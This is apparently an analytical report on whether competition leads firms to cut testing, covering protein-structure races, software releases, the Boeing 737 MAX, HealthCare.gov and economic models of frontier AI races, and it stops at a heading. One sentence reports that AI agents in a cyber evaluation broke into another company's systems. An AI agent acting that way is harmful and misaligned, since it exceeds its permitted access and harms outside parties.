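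Valuable structures from the centres were worse than the centres' other structures by only about 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.65 in the ordinary laboratories, which suggests that difficulty is not the whole explanation. Hill and Stein attribute the difference, about 0.4, to competition, which they estimate also shortened the work by more than four months. On these figures, competition explains about 60 per cent of the quality gap in the ordinary laboratories (own calculation). The share could be higher, because the centres may care a little about priority too, or lower, if the centres' valuable proteins were easier than the laboratories' in ways that the data do not record.

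The loss of quality mattered in practice. Hill and Stein cite thresholds for resolution and fit that a structure should meet to be useful in designing drugs. About 35 per cent of the ordinary laboratories' structures missed the resolution threshold, and about 45 per cent missed the fit threshold.

Hill and Stein got a weaker result from a more obvious test, which compared structures that turned out to be in a race with those that did not. The racing teams had finished about five months sooner, but their work was not measurably worse. Their explanation is that scientists respond to the rivals they expect, and whether a race actually happened is a poor guide to what they expected.

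To get round this, Hill and Stein used the fact that human proteins attract more races than those of other species. This method links a rise of 3.3 percentage points in the chance of a race to a fall of 0.2 standard deviations in quality. If the chance rose from zero to 100%, the fall would be 7 standard deviations, but they say their data contain no comparison that extreme. Noise in the measure of racing should also have weakened the simple estimates for time and quality by about the same factor. The two methods' estimates differ by a factor of 12 for time and nearly 400 for quality, or about 100 for quality if the simple estimate is at the edge of its margin of error (own calculations). Noise therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap, and human proteins may differ in some other way, so the comparison with the non-racing centres deserves more weight.

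In an experiment, Hill and Stein also asked structural biologists to imagine a project with early results, telling some that a rival team was very likely and others that one was very unlikely. The 309 who replied expected to spend 11 months on the project if a rival was very likely and 17 if one was very unlikely. A likely rival lowered an index of the checks they planned before submitting the paper by only 3.4 per cent. The effect on repeating or adding experiments was larger, at 5 to 10 per cent. Results were similar among more than 8,000 scientists in other fields, though fewer than one in ten of those contacted replied, and people may not admit how many checks they would skip.

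Second place still has value in this field. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein estimate that the losing team receives 21 per cent fewer citations and is less likely to publish in a top journal. That would split citations between two teams about 56 to 44 (own calculation). In the earlier preemption example, a lead of 55 to 45 was enough to cut testing by more than half, so a strong response to a modest prize is not surprising.

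### Studies of software

The evidence on software is thinner. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010) studied how the number of vendors sharing a security flaw affected how long each took to release a patch. They separated rivals in the same market from companies that sold a different kind of product with the same flaw, and found that both groups influenced how quickly a vendor patched.

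The influence of companies that were not rivals makes it harder to tell whether competition caused a rushed release. One vendor's patch can show attackers where a flaw is, which exposes the customers of every other vendor whose product has it. Another vendor may then hurry to protect its customers, even if it doesn't fear losing them to the company that patched first. From the outside, this would look the same as a response to competition.

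Arora and colleagues measure quality by time to patch. This is a reasonable measure of service after release, but it doesn't measure how many faults the product had on the first day. A market could have both faster patches and buggier releases, as it does in Roy and Bagchi's model when the cost of delay is high.

Studies of the Firefox browser come closer to measuring release quality. In 2011 its maker, Mozilla, switched from long gaps between versions to releasing one every six weeks, as Google already did with Chrome. *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2012) compared versions from before and after the change. Users did not meet significantly more faults after release, and Mozilla fixed faults faster, but the program crashed sooner after users started it. *On Rapid Releases and Software Testing* (Mäntylä, Adams and colleagues, 2015) found that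 testers of the rapid versions ran a narrower range of tests and concentrated on the riskiest features.

A version released after six weeks contains less new code than one released after a year, so it needs less testing. The Firefox results therefore do not show what happens when a seller tests the same program less. They also do not measure competition. Chrome may have prompted Mozilla's change, but other browsers and other factors also changed over the same period.

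| Study | What varies | Quality at release? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and Stein, archive data | Likely competition for a protein | Yes | About 0.4 standard deviations worse, four months sooner |
| Hill and Stein, experiment | Stated chance of a rival | Only the checks people say they would run | 3.4 per cent lower on an index of checks, six months sooner |
| Arora and colleagues | Number of vendors sharing a flaw | No, speed of repair only | Rivals and non-rivals both affect patching |
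| Khomh and colleagues | Length of the release cycle | Yes | No significant rise in faults, but earlier crashes |

None of these studies measures both the strength of competition and the faults in software at release. The effect that Hill and Stein found may differ in size for software. Researchers get credit for a protein structure once, and improving it usually takes a new experiment, while a software maker can often release a fix at little cost.

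### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program called MCAS pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months and published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

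Competition from Airbus clearly influenced Boeing's decision to start the MAX programme. Airbus launched the A320neo, a more fuel-efficient version of its competing A320, in December 2010. Boeing launched the MAX in August 2011, weeks after American Airlines, a major customer, placed a large order with Airbus. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the A320neo led to extensive efforts to cut costs and keep to the schedule.

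Boeing faced a cost of delay because Airbus could take more orders for as long as the MAX was unavailable. But Boeing was not racing to be first. The A320neo entered service in January 2016, and the MAX first carried airline passengers in May 2017.

There is some evidence that Boeing cut tests. AirInsight, an aviation news site, reports that the committee's examples of cost pressure include fewer hours for testing cockpit systems. Linking that cut to the crashes would require showing that the missing tests would have covered MCAS. Other evidence of pressure is less relevant to the fault. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* reports that managers put countdown clocks in conference rooms. There were also warnings in 2018 that the pace of production was affecting safety, but rushed production in 2018 cannot explain a design that regulators had approved in March 2017.

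Boeing also had early evidence of the danger. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond within about four seconds. The company had more than four years before approval to act on this finding, so a shortage of testing time is a poor explanation for its decision to leave the design unchanged.

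Competition may have been part of Boeing's reason for not drawing attention to MCAS. Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which would have cost airlines money and made the MAX harder to sell against the A320neo. Drawing attention to MCAS could have put that goal at risk. Without rivals, Boeing would still have had some reason to avoid expensive training, because airlines could have kept their old aircraft longer, but it would have lost fewer sales by requiring it.

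The committee rejects any single cause. It blames engineers' faulty assumptions, managers' lack of openness and very weak oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing. Its finding on competition is also disputed. AirlineRatings' *Is the US congressional report on the 737 MAX flawed?* calls that finding the most glaring of the report's errors and objects that it rests partly on a newspaper article. One party's staff produced the report, but they had about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews, so a weak newspaper source would not be enough to dismiss the finding.

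Competition from the A320neo is a well-supported explanation for the MAX's existence and schedule, and a plausible one for the decision to play down MCAS. The evidence that it caused the fault by leading to too little testing is much weaker.

### HealthCare.gov

HealthCare.gov had no rival. The US government built the website so that people could buy health insurance in states that had not set up their own marketplaces. It opened on 1 October 2013 and immediately suffered outages and malfunctions.

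HHS OIG's *HealthCare.gov*, a case study by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, traces the project from the passage of the Affordable Care Act in 2010 to 2015. The investigators interviewed 86 officials, staff and contractors. According to The Daily Signal, they concluded that the project faced a high risk of failure because it was technically complex, its deadline was fixed, and its mission, scope and funding were uncertain.

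The date did not move, but the work before it took longer than planned. According to Healthcare Dive, one cause was that officials spent too much time developing policy and left too little for building the website. No one was clearly in charge, and decisions came late. Testing is usually the last stage of a project, so when earlier stages overrun and the date is fixed, there is less time to test. Contractors told a House committee in October 2013 that tests of the complete system had begun only about two weeks before the launch. GAO, the auditor that works for Congress, later recommended improvements in system testing, requirements and oversight.

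These faults were easy to find, since many appeared as soon as large numbers of people used the site. The agency also resisted hearing bad news, according to the inspector general, so staff warnings would have had less effect than they should.

HealthCare.gov still had a high cost of delay. A later launch would have left people waiting for insurance and embarrassed the government that had promised it. In the release formula, d counts that cost the same way it counts customers lost to a rival. Evidence that managers felt they could not wait is therefore not evidence of competition. An investigator has to find out what the managers expected to lose by waiting, and whether they expected to lose it to a rival.

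### Explanations that need no rival

Austin (2001), in *The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development*, models developers who care about quality but fear that missing a deadline will hurt their careers, and who can take shortcuts their managers do not see. Austin shows that adding slack to each deadline, the usual remedy, does not always protect quality. Very tight deadlines can eliminate shortcuts, because if nearly everyone misses the deadline, missing it does little damage to anyone's reputation, and developers can do the work properly.

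Competition may be why a manager sets a deadline, but developers in a government office or on a program for internal use also have to choose whether to take shortcuts to meet one. If shortcuts caused the undertested release, the records will include tests marked as complete that nobody ran in full. More time would not necessarily have helped, and the company's products should have similar faults in markets where it has no rivals.

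Buyers who cannot see quality give a seller little reason to test, with or without rivals. If sellers test for longer once customers get better information, for example when an independent laboratory starts to publish test results, and the number of rivals has not changed, then poor information was part of the cause. But public information may not be enough to prevent rushing. Anyone can look up the quality scores of a structure in the protein archive, and teams rushed anyway because most of the credit went to whoever was first.

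*Harm that others bear.* A seller that ignores harm to outsiders is likely to test more carefully for faults that cost it money than for faults that don't. Its program might handle payments almost perfectly but protect customers' data badly. Pressure from a rival would shorten testing in general, so both kinds of fault should become more common. Comparing the two within one release is a rough way to tell these causes apart, provided that both kinds of fault are about equally hard to find.

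A seller may release software early because it can patch it cheaply afterwards. We would expect such a seller to keep testing after the release and budget for repairs, whereas a seller that only wants to save money has no reason to do either. *Sell First, Fix Later* compares software with physical goods, for which each repaired copy costs money. It finds that, at comparable costs, a software monopolist releases its product with more bugs than a monopolist selling physical goods, and then invests more in support. Even a company with no rivals may therefore ship a program with many known faults as part of a sensible plan.

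The 2003 working-paper version of *Sell First, Fix Later* also finds that when two sellers compete, the one whose product customers value more always enters the market earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but customers get to use it sooner and receive more patches. This result carries less weight than the finding about monopolists because the abstract of the 2006 journal article no longer mentions it.

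In the model, a monopolist releases later than is best for society, so a rival that brings the release forward may move it closer to the best date. Showing that competition caused an early release is therefore not enough to show that the release was a mistake.

This defence works only if repairs are cheap and the harm can be reversed. Neither was true of the 737 MAX, whose software was corrected only after passengers had died. Protein structures are an intermediate case. Hill and Stein find that later teams eventually recover most of the lost quality, but usually by repeating the experiment, at about $120,000 each time. They estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion, and say that slowing down the first team would have been cheaper.

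*Users who find faults for the seller.* August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, model a seller whose users send in automatic reports when a program fails. Before release, each remaining fault is found at a rate θ_f that depends on the company's own testing. After release, the rate becomes

α·N(t)·θ_u

where N(t) is now the number of users, α is the share of them who agree to send reports, and θ_u is the rate at which each of those users finds a given fault. As the number of users grows, they can find faults much faster than the company could. Mozilla, for example, was receiving 2.5 million crash reports a day by 2010.

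In the running example, the company finds faults at a rate of 0.06. If half of all users send reports, and each reporting user finds a given fault at a rate of 0.00001, then 12,000 users find faults as fast as the company's testers (own calculation). A seller without rivals may release early to get this unpaid testing.

Faults also slow the program's spread in this model, and they damage the seller's reputation in proportion to the number of users. August and Niculescu find that when users report more faults, the seller should sometimes release later. One possible reason is that the seller must pay to process the reports, so it may save money by removing more faults before release. A high rate of user reports is therefore not enough to explain an early release. Better evidence would be that the seller planned for the reports by starting with a public test version, making reporting automatic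 and assigning staff to handle them.

### How much competition can claim

The causes of an undertested release multiply each other's effects, so the blame can't be divided into percentages that add up to 100. Suppose the seller in the running example has a cost of delay of 4 because of a rival, and also pays only 10 of the 30 that each field fault costs. It releases at time 11.9 with 16.7 faults left. It would leave only 3.33 if there were no rival, or if the rival remained but the seller paid the full 30 per fault (own calculations). Removing either cause gets rid of 80 per cent of the faults, so competition and unpaid harm can each correctly be blamed for 80 per cent.

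The figure of about 60 per cent from the protein data is the share of the difference in quality between more and less valuable projects that disappears among teams with little reason to race. It does not mean that competition causes 60 per cent of all poor work in the field, and there is no equivalent figure for software.

Competition can explain much of a faulty release when records show that a rival's action led the seller to change its date or drop tests, and when those tests would probably have found the fault. The 737 MAX meets the first condition better than the second. If the only evidence is that the seller had rivals and shipped a faulty product, competition is no better supported than the other five causes in the table.

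## Carrying the models over to frontier AI developers

A frontier AI developer also has to decide when to stop testing and release, and each term in the software formulas has a rough counterpart in its work. Some of these counterparts differ so much from the software terms that the formulas no longer give a release date. Economists and others have therefore built separate models of AI races, in which developers choose how much risk to take and one developer's failure can ruin all of them.

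### The release formula, term by term

Testing in the models corresponds to safety evaluation at an AI developer. The developer's staff, and sometimes outside testers, check whether a model can help with dangerous tasks and try to make it misbehave. This work requires computing capacity as well as labor. Gan points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) that serving customers, training stronger models and safety research all draw on the same chips. The cost of a unit of testing, c1, therefore includes whatever the developer could have earned by using those chips for something else.

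A software tester who finds a fault can usually trace it to specific lines of code and correct them. If evaluators find that an AI model gives dangerous instructions, the developer can retrain it, add a filter or restrict who may use it. Retraining can change behaviour that earlier tests covered, so the assumption that repairs never introduce new faults is harder to justify for AI models than for conventional software.

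The fault-detection curve has no accepted equivalent for AI models. The basic model requires a number of initial faults and a rate of finding them, but nobody can count the faults in an AI model, partly because one weakness may show up in thousands of differently worded requests. Evaluators can only sample its behaviour. If it handles 10,000 requests well, and those requests are a random sample of real use, evaluators can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000. At 100 million requests a day, that still allows about 30,000 failures a day (own calculation). The sample is also rarely random, because people who want to misuse a model look for the requests that testers missed.

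The stopping rule in the basic model depends on N′(t), the number of faults that another unit of testing would find. An AI developer can see that its testers are finding fewer problems, but it can't tell whether few problems remain or the testers have run out of ideas.

Repairing an AI model after release is easier than repairing ordinary software if the developer runs the model on its own computers, because it can change or withdraw the model for every user at once. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can keep a copy that the developer cannot recall. Roy and Bagchi's model, in which a seller releases earlier and with more faults because it can patch them afterwards, therefore applies only when the developer keeps the weights to itself. A developer that publishes them should test for longer, provided it pays for the faults that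 it cannot repair.

Much of the cost of a field fault may be external harm. Some of it may also be irreversible, since withdrawing a model does not undo an attack already carried out with its help. And a company cannot lose more than it is worth. Suppose a fault has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but a company worth $100 billion can expect to lose at most $100 million (own calculation). Even under strict liability, the company would therefore take into account only a tenth of the expected harm.

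The release formula adds up the costs of separate faults. That works for crashes and lost records, but not for a disaster that ends the developer's business, or everyone's. The race models therefore use a probability of disaster instead.

The formula counts no cost from a fault until the product is released to customers. An AI model can do damage while only its developer is using it. According to METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Delaying a release does not prevent this kind of harm if the developer keeps using the model internally. For such risks, the relevant date is when the model first gets access to tools and networks.

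A developer also loses less by delaying a release if it can use the model internally. It gives up sales, but it can still use the model to write code and run experiments for the next one. If it pauses training, it falls behind in research as well. We therefore expect developers to postpone releases more readily than they pause development.

### What a leader can afford

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the oldest and simplest of the AI race models. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's s is the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster.

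A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. The number e, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, measures how much a team dislikes losing. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's abilities, with the leader ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can win only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. It would then expect about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. Cutting safety to win is worthwhile only if

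s − Δ > (1 − e)s

or, after rearranging, s > Δ/e. The most safety the leader can afford without provoking the rival is therefore Δ/e, or 1 if that is smaller.

With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 at e = 1, which gives an 80 per cent chance of disaster, and 0.5 at e = 0.4, which gives a 50 per cent chance. Two equally able teams take no precautions, however mild their rivalry, because each can win by being slightly less careful than the other.

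Armstrong and colleagues also ask what happens when the teams know less. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and μ, so a large μ means skill matters more than cutting corners. The table gives the chance of disaster for μ = 2, based on their formulas (own calculations).

| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
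| Nobody's ability, not even their own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in every row, and so does more information, which Armstrong and colleagues call surprising. A team that does not know where it stands only slightly improves its chance of winning each time it drops a precaution. For a team that knows a rival is right behind it, dropping that precaution may decide whether it wins.

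Neither result always holds. If μ and e are both 0.5, two teams face a 67 per cent chance of disaster when they know everyone's ability and 78 per cent when they know only their own. If teams know only their own ability and ability matters a great deal, more teams make the race safer, because only weak teams then take risks and a weak team seldom beats many others. At μ = 10 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 0.75 to 0.04 per cent (own calculations).

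The exact figures depend on the arbitrary assumption that a team always gives up one unit of capability for each unit of safety. Each team also chooses only once, so it cannot respond to what the others do.

### Unsafe conduct that spreads by imitation

In *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), virtual developers race in pairs and learn from one another by copying the strategies that earn more. Some are always safe, some are never safe, and others start out safe and then do whatever their opponent did in the previous round. An unsafe developer works u times as fast as a safe one and saves the cost of precautions, but with probability p it suffers a setback that wipes out its earnings.

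When the final prize is close, it far outweighs anything a developer earns along the way, and a short calculation reproduces the main result. Count earnings per round, with the whole prize worth 1 per round to a safe winner. Two safe developers share the prize and earn 1/2 each. Two unsafe ones also share it, but they get it u times sooner and may lose it, so each expects (1 − p)u/2. All developers are better off being safe if

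p > 1 − 1/u

An unsafe developer that meets a safe one expects (1 − p)u, and the safe one gets nothing. Suppose a developer is equally likely to meet either kind. Safe conduct then earns more on average only if 1/2 is greater than (1 − p)u + (1 − p)u/2, which gives

p > 1 − 1/(3u)

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. Above 78 per cent, safe conduct spreads by itself. Between the two, developers would all be better off if everyone acted safely, but unsafe conduct spreads anyway. Below 33 per cent, unsafe conduct is best for the developers as a group, and Han and colleagues warn that regulation could then do harm.

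That warning depends on whose losses count. Han and colleagues measure welfare by the developers' average earnings, which leaves out people outside the race. They report that sharing a setback among the racers does not change the results. If each setback also cost outsiders ten times what the developer would have earned, the lower threshold would fall from 33 per cent to about 3 per cent (own calculation).

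When the prize is far away, income from each round matters more, and safe conduct can win out even when the risks are much lower. In one of their examples, the prize is 10,000 and each round brings in 4. The prize is worth 100 per round over 100 rounds but only 0.01 per round over a million (own calculation), so in the longer race there is little reason to risk a steady income for it.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested this kind of conduct in a laboratory, where pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe development was faster and paid more immediately, but it built up a risk that could reach 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. Unsafe choices depended not only on participants' attitudes to risk but also on their early habits, what their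 opponent did and their fear of falling behind. The participants were not running companies, and the risk fell only on the person who took it, so this is weak evidence about AI developers. It does support the assumption that people respond to their opponent's conduct as well as to the odds.

### The rival who is not quite close enough

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states racing to use a dangerous technology, and say that similar dynamics arise between technology firms. The states' understanding of the technology grows over time, partly by chance, through three levels, and at the third level the technology is safe. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it carries a higher risk of disaster,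 and both states would suffer from one. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, and losing the race reduces the loser's payoff by e, which is less than 1.

Each state would like to wait for the safe version, but the other may win in the meantime. Suppose the two are level, at the second stage of understanding. Waiting leaves each with an even chance of losing, which costs e/2 on average. Suppose that deploying the weaker version now would settle the race with probability w, including a probability δ of disaster. Deploying is worthwhile if

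w·e/2 > δ

If that version has a 10% chance of settling the race and a 1% chance of causing a disaster, both states wait as long as enmity, e, is no more than 0.2 (own calculation). Above that level, at least one of them gambles.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford and colleagues find that a close race can be safer than an uneven one. A state that is behind may deploy a technology it barely understands if losing would do it serious harm and it has a reasonable chance of winning without catching up. If it caught up, it could reach the same performance more safely. A state so far behind that it has little chance of winning is harmless, since it does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. The most dangerous rival is therefore behind but still able to win. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues find that a wider gap always makes the outcome safer when information is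 public. The results differ because in their model only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, and the leader always wins.

Making a technology safer can also increase the overall chance of disaster. In one example with e = 0.3, the states always deploy the most powerful version they have if its risk of disaster is below about 17 per cent. If the risk is above about 20 per cent, they can sustain more cautious behaviour, in which neither deploys anything while one is ahead and both deploy the weaker version if they draw level. Safety research that lowered the risk from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Once the states are deploying their most powerful versions, further safety improvements do reduce the danger.

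Stafford and colleagues call this risk compensation, which means taking more risk because each risky act has become safer. Their figures come from the least dangerous equilibrium in each case, and real rivals might settle on a more dangerous one.

### When firms can slow down together

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would hold back without a government forcing them to. In their model, each firm continuously chooses a development speed between 0 and 1. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, which is less than 1. While the more capable firm is ahead of what is known to be safe, a disaster can end both firms' profits at any time. A firm's progress raises its own profit at rate α and lowers its rival's at a smaller rate β.

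The two firms can race at full speed or keep pace with safety, at speed g. In the simplest case, the risk of disaster is a constant λ per unit of time whenever the leader is ahead of safety. A firm that slows down alone gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α. If both slow down, each gives up only (1 − g)(α − β), because its rival's slowdown makes up for part of the loss. This gives three cases:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race.
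- If λ is above (1 − g)α, keeping pace with safety is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.
- If λ lies between the two, both are equilibria, and each firm does best to do what it expects the other to do.

Fudenberg and Koh extend this to risks that grow with the distance from safety. In one of their examples (α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3), the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the growing risk is equivalent to a constant 0.9. Two firms that start level with safety each get 0.40 if both keep pace with it forever and 0.34 if both race forever (own calculation). But if its rival races on, a firm with a small lead gets 0.3396 by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing. A rival that keeps racing can therefore deter a firm from slowing down, even though both would gain by slowing down together.

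Firms can also hide progress by keeping new models inside the company. In another version of the model, a rival sees a firm's progress only after a fixed lag, so a firm that abandons restraint can build a lead before the rival responds. For intermediate risks, Fudenberg and Koh show that joint restraint holds only if the lag is short enough. With the values above and a constant λ of 0.9, the longest lag that sustains restraint is 0.61 units of time, in which a racing firm would multiply its profit by 3.4 if its rival made no progress. If λ is 0.6, the longest lag is only 0.09 units, in which profit would grow by 19 per cent (own calculations).

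Armstrong and colleagues found instead that information makes races more dangerous, because the teams in their model choose only once. A team that learns a rival is close can respond only by cutting its own precautions. Fudenberg and Koh's firms move continuously, so a firm that can see its rival can also respond to it, and the prospect of that response restrains both. Developers train and release AI models repeatedly, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's model better, at least until somebody builds a system that ends the race.

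*Cooperating against Catastrophe* leaves out some things that matter for developers. It assumes that both firms know the size of the risk and agree about it, but real developers may disagree, and a firm that believes λ is low will race even if it is wrong. It also assumes that neither firm can speed up safety research. In the version with a lag, risk begins only when a firm deploys a model, so hidden models cause no harm.

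### How much of the speed comes from the prize

Gan numerically models a race between three AI labs during a "takeoff period", which starts when an AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing capacity to spend on making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three, and finishing early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize.

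When all three labs spend half their capacity on this research, one more month of delay by all of them would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083, which takes the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to about 73. A lab that waits alone controls only a third of that hazard, so it gains about 2.75 per cent of what it stands to win. It loses 0.25 per cent to discounting and 2.5 per cent because its chance of winning the prize falls. These losses equal the gain, so no lab changes its speed. Under a rule covering all three labs, the gain would be the full 8.3 per cent and the loss only the 0.25 per cent from discounting, because one of the labs wins the prize in any case. Such a rule would therefore slow all three down much further.

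| Case in Gan's model | Share of computing spent on capability | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three labs race, but an early finish counts for half as much | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Three labs, with the prize awarded regardless of speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

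The contest for the prize is pure business stealing. Removing it alone lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, about 91 per cent of the reduction achieved by a common rule. But if each lab first has to count all the hazard from its own research, removing the contest accounts for only 39 per cent of that reduction. Gan averages the two orders to get 65 per cent. The two causes magnify each other, as the causes of undertested releases do, so no single percentage is right.

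These results are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose a research share of 50 per cent. The finding that the contest explains much of the speed is therefore partly a result of how Gan fitted the model. If full-speed development carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead, the average share falls to 44 per cent. The labs in the model also earn nothing from customers during the period, which may be why the best common rule is close to a complete halt.

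Two other results depend less on the exact numbers. If every lab had to spend 25 per cent of its computing on safety instead of 5 per cent, the labs would respond by racing faster, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 per cent. This is much like the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues found. Each lab also has a stronger reason to race when there are more labs. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) uses a different set-up and reaches a related conclusion, that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it from safety toward speed. It also finds that in a large enough market, firms race even though the AI they are racing to build has a negative expected value, presumably because staying out does not protect a firm from a disaster that a rival causes.

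### A private failure and a shared disaster

In the release games, a seller that fails bears the loss itself and its rival benefits, whereas in the race models the failure ruins the rival too. The earlier preemption example, with customers split 60 to 40, shows how much this difference matters. The sellers there stopped undercutting each other at time 10.2 because releasing second still earned 0.25.

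Now suppose that the first release avoids disaster with probability 1 − e^(−0.06t), and that a disaster leaves both sellers with nothing. If the first release goes well, the second follows at once without further risk. At time 10.2, the first seller's expected payoff is 0.25 and the second's is 0.17. The first seller expects one and a half times as much as the second at every other date too, because both face the same risk of disaster. Waiting for the rival to release first no longer protects a seller, so each tries to release before the other until neither tests at all (own calculation). Equally matched teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model reach the same outcome.

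*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) combines the two families in a similar way. In its model, safety follows 1 − e^(−λτ), the same shape as the fault-detection curve, and either of two equal players may preempt the other. The paper lists the restriction to two players and the fixed rate of learning about safety among its limitations.

A shared danger can restrain rivals, as high risk does in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The outcome again depends on whether a player can respond. In the calculation above, the first release settles everything, so rivals cannot respond to it. If developers instead take many smaller steps that the others can see, each can slow down or speed up in response before the worst happens.

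### Does the winner take all?

People often justify haste by saying that a rival will build the technology anyway. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes this argument, which it summarizes as "if we don't build it, then they will". In Fudenberg and Koh's low-risk case, as in a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the best choice whatever the rival does. In their middle case, a firm should race only if it expects its rival to race, so saying that a race is unavoidable could help cause one.

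The evidence on customers is another reason to doubt that the winner takes everything. Leads among AI models have lasted weeks, and many buyers use several models or switch between them. In the model from *Racing to the Precipice*, easy switching lowers enmity (e), which lets the leader choose a higher level of safety. But short leads mean that Δ, the leader's margin, is also small, which has the opposite effect. A lead of 0.02 with an enmity of 0.1 allows a safety level of 0.2, the same as a lead of 0.2 with an enmity of 1, so a smaller prize for winning does not guarantee caution when the race is close.

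*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a race between countries in which the winner's advantage, W, ranges from 0 to 1. A country that wins safely gets 1, and one that loses safely gets 1 − W. Racing lowers safety from 1 to 0.85. Suppose the two countries are level and only the winner's safety matters. If racing made victory certain, a country whose rival had paused would expect 0.85 from racing and 1 − W/2 from pausing too. Racing would be the better choice only if W were above 0.3, and W would have to be higher still if racing merely improved the odds of winning (own calculation). An advantage well below the maximum could therefore start a race, but a small one could not.

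In Gan's model, an even weaker contest gives labs a reason not to wait. A month's head start raises a lab's chance of winning the prize only from 33.3 to about 35 per cent (own calculation), yet that small advantage accounts for most of the loss that deters a lab from waiting. Developers may therefore still have reason to race even if AI is not a winner-takes-all market.

Today's short leads may also be misleading. If AI models speed up AI research, the same lead in time becomes a much larger lead in capability. Gan measures capability from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. By the formulas, a lab that is one month behind trails by 0.013 after the first month, but by 0.25 when the leader reaches 1 (own calculation). The speed-up is an assumption about the future that markets for today's models can neither confirm nor refute. Developers who believe it could rationally hurry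 now, even while their current customers switch between developers.

### What the record could show

All of these models can produce careless developers, so evidence of carelessness alone does not favour any of them. They make different predictions about which developer will cut precautions and what will have changed beforehand.

| Model | Precautions should weaken when | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
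| Release formula with a cost of delay | A rival is about to take customers, especially if the developer can change its model after release | Dates and test plans stay the same when rivals announce releases |
| Armstrong and colleagues | The two leading developers draw closer | A clear leader is no more careful than developers in a close race |
| Han and colleagues | Developers think the final prize is near | Developers who expect it soon behave like those who expect it much later |
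| Stafford and colleagues | A developer is behind but could still win, or new safeguards make a powerful model seem safe enough | Developers who are behind test as much as the leader, and better safeguards do not lead to bolder releases |
| Gan | More labs compete, or an early finish counts for more | A developer slows down a great deal by itself, with no common rule |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Developers think the risk is low, or cannot see one another's progress | Developers who agree that the risk is very high, and can see one another's progress, go on racing |

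The release formula is the easiest to check, because release dates are public. The safety level in a race model isn't public, and the length of testing is a poor substitute for it when nobody knows how much risk a week of tests removes. An investigator can more often establish whether a developer skipped a promised test, released an AI model before outside testers had finished, or changed its own rules shortly after a rival's launch.

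## What frontier AI developers did under competition, 2022 to 2026

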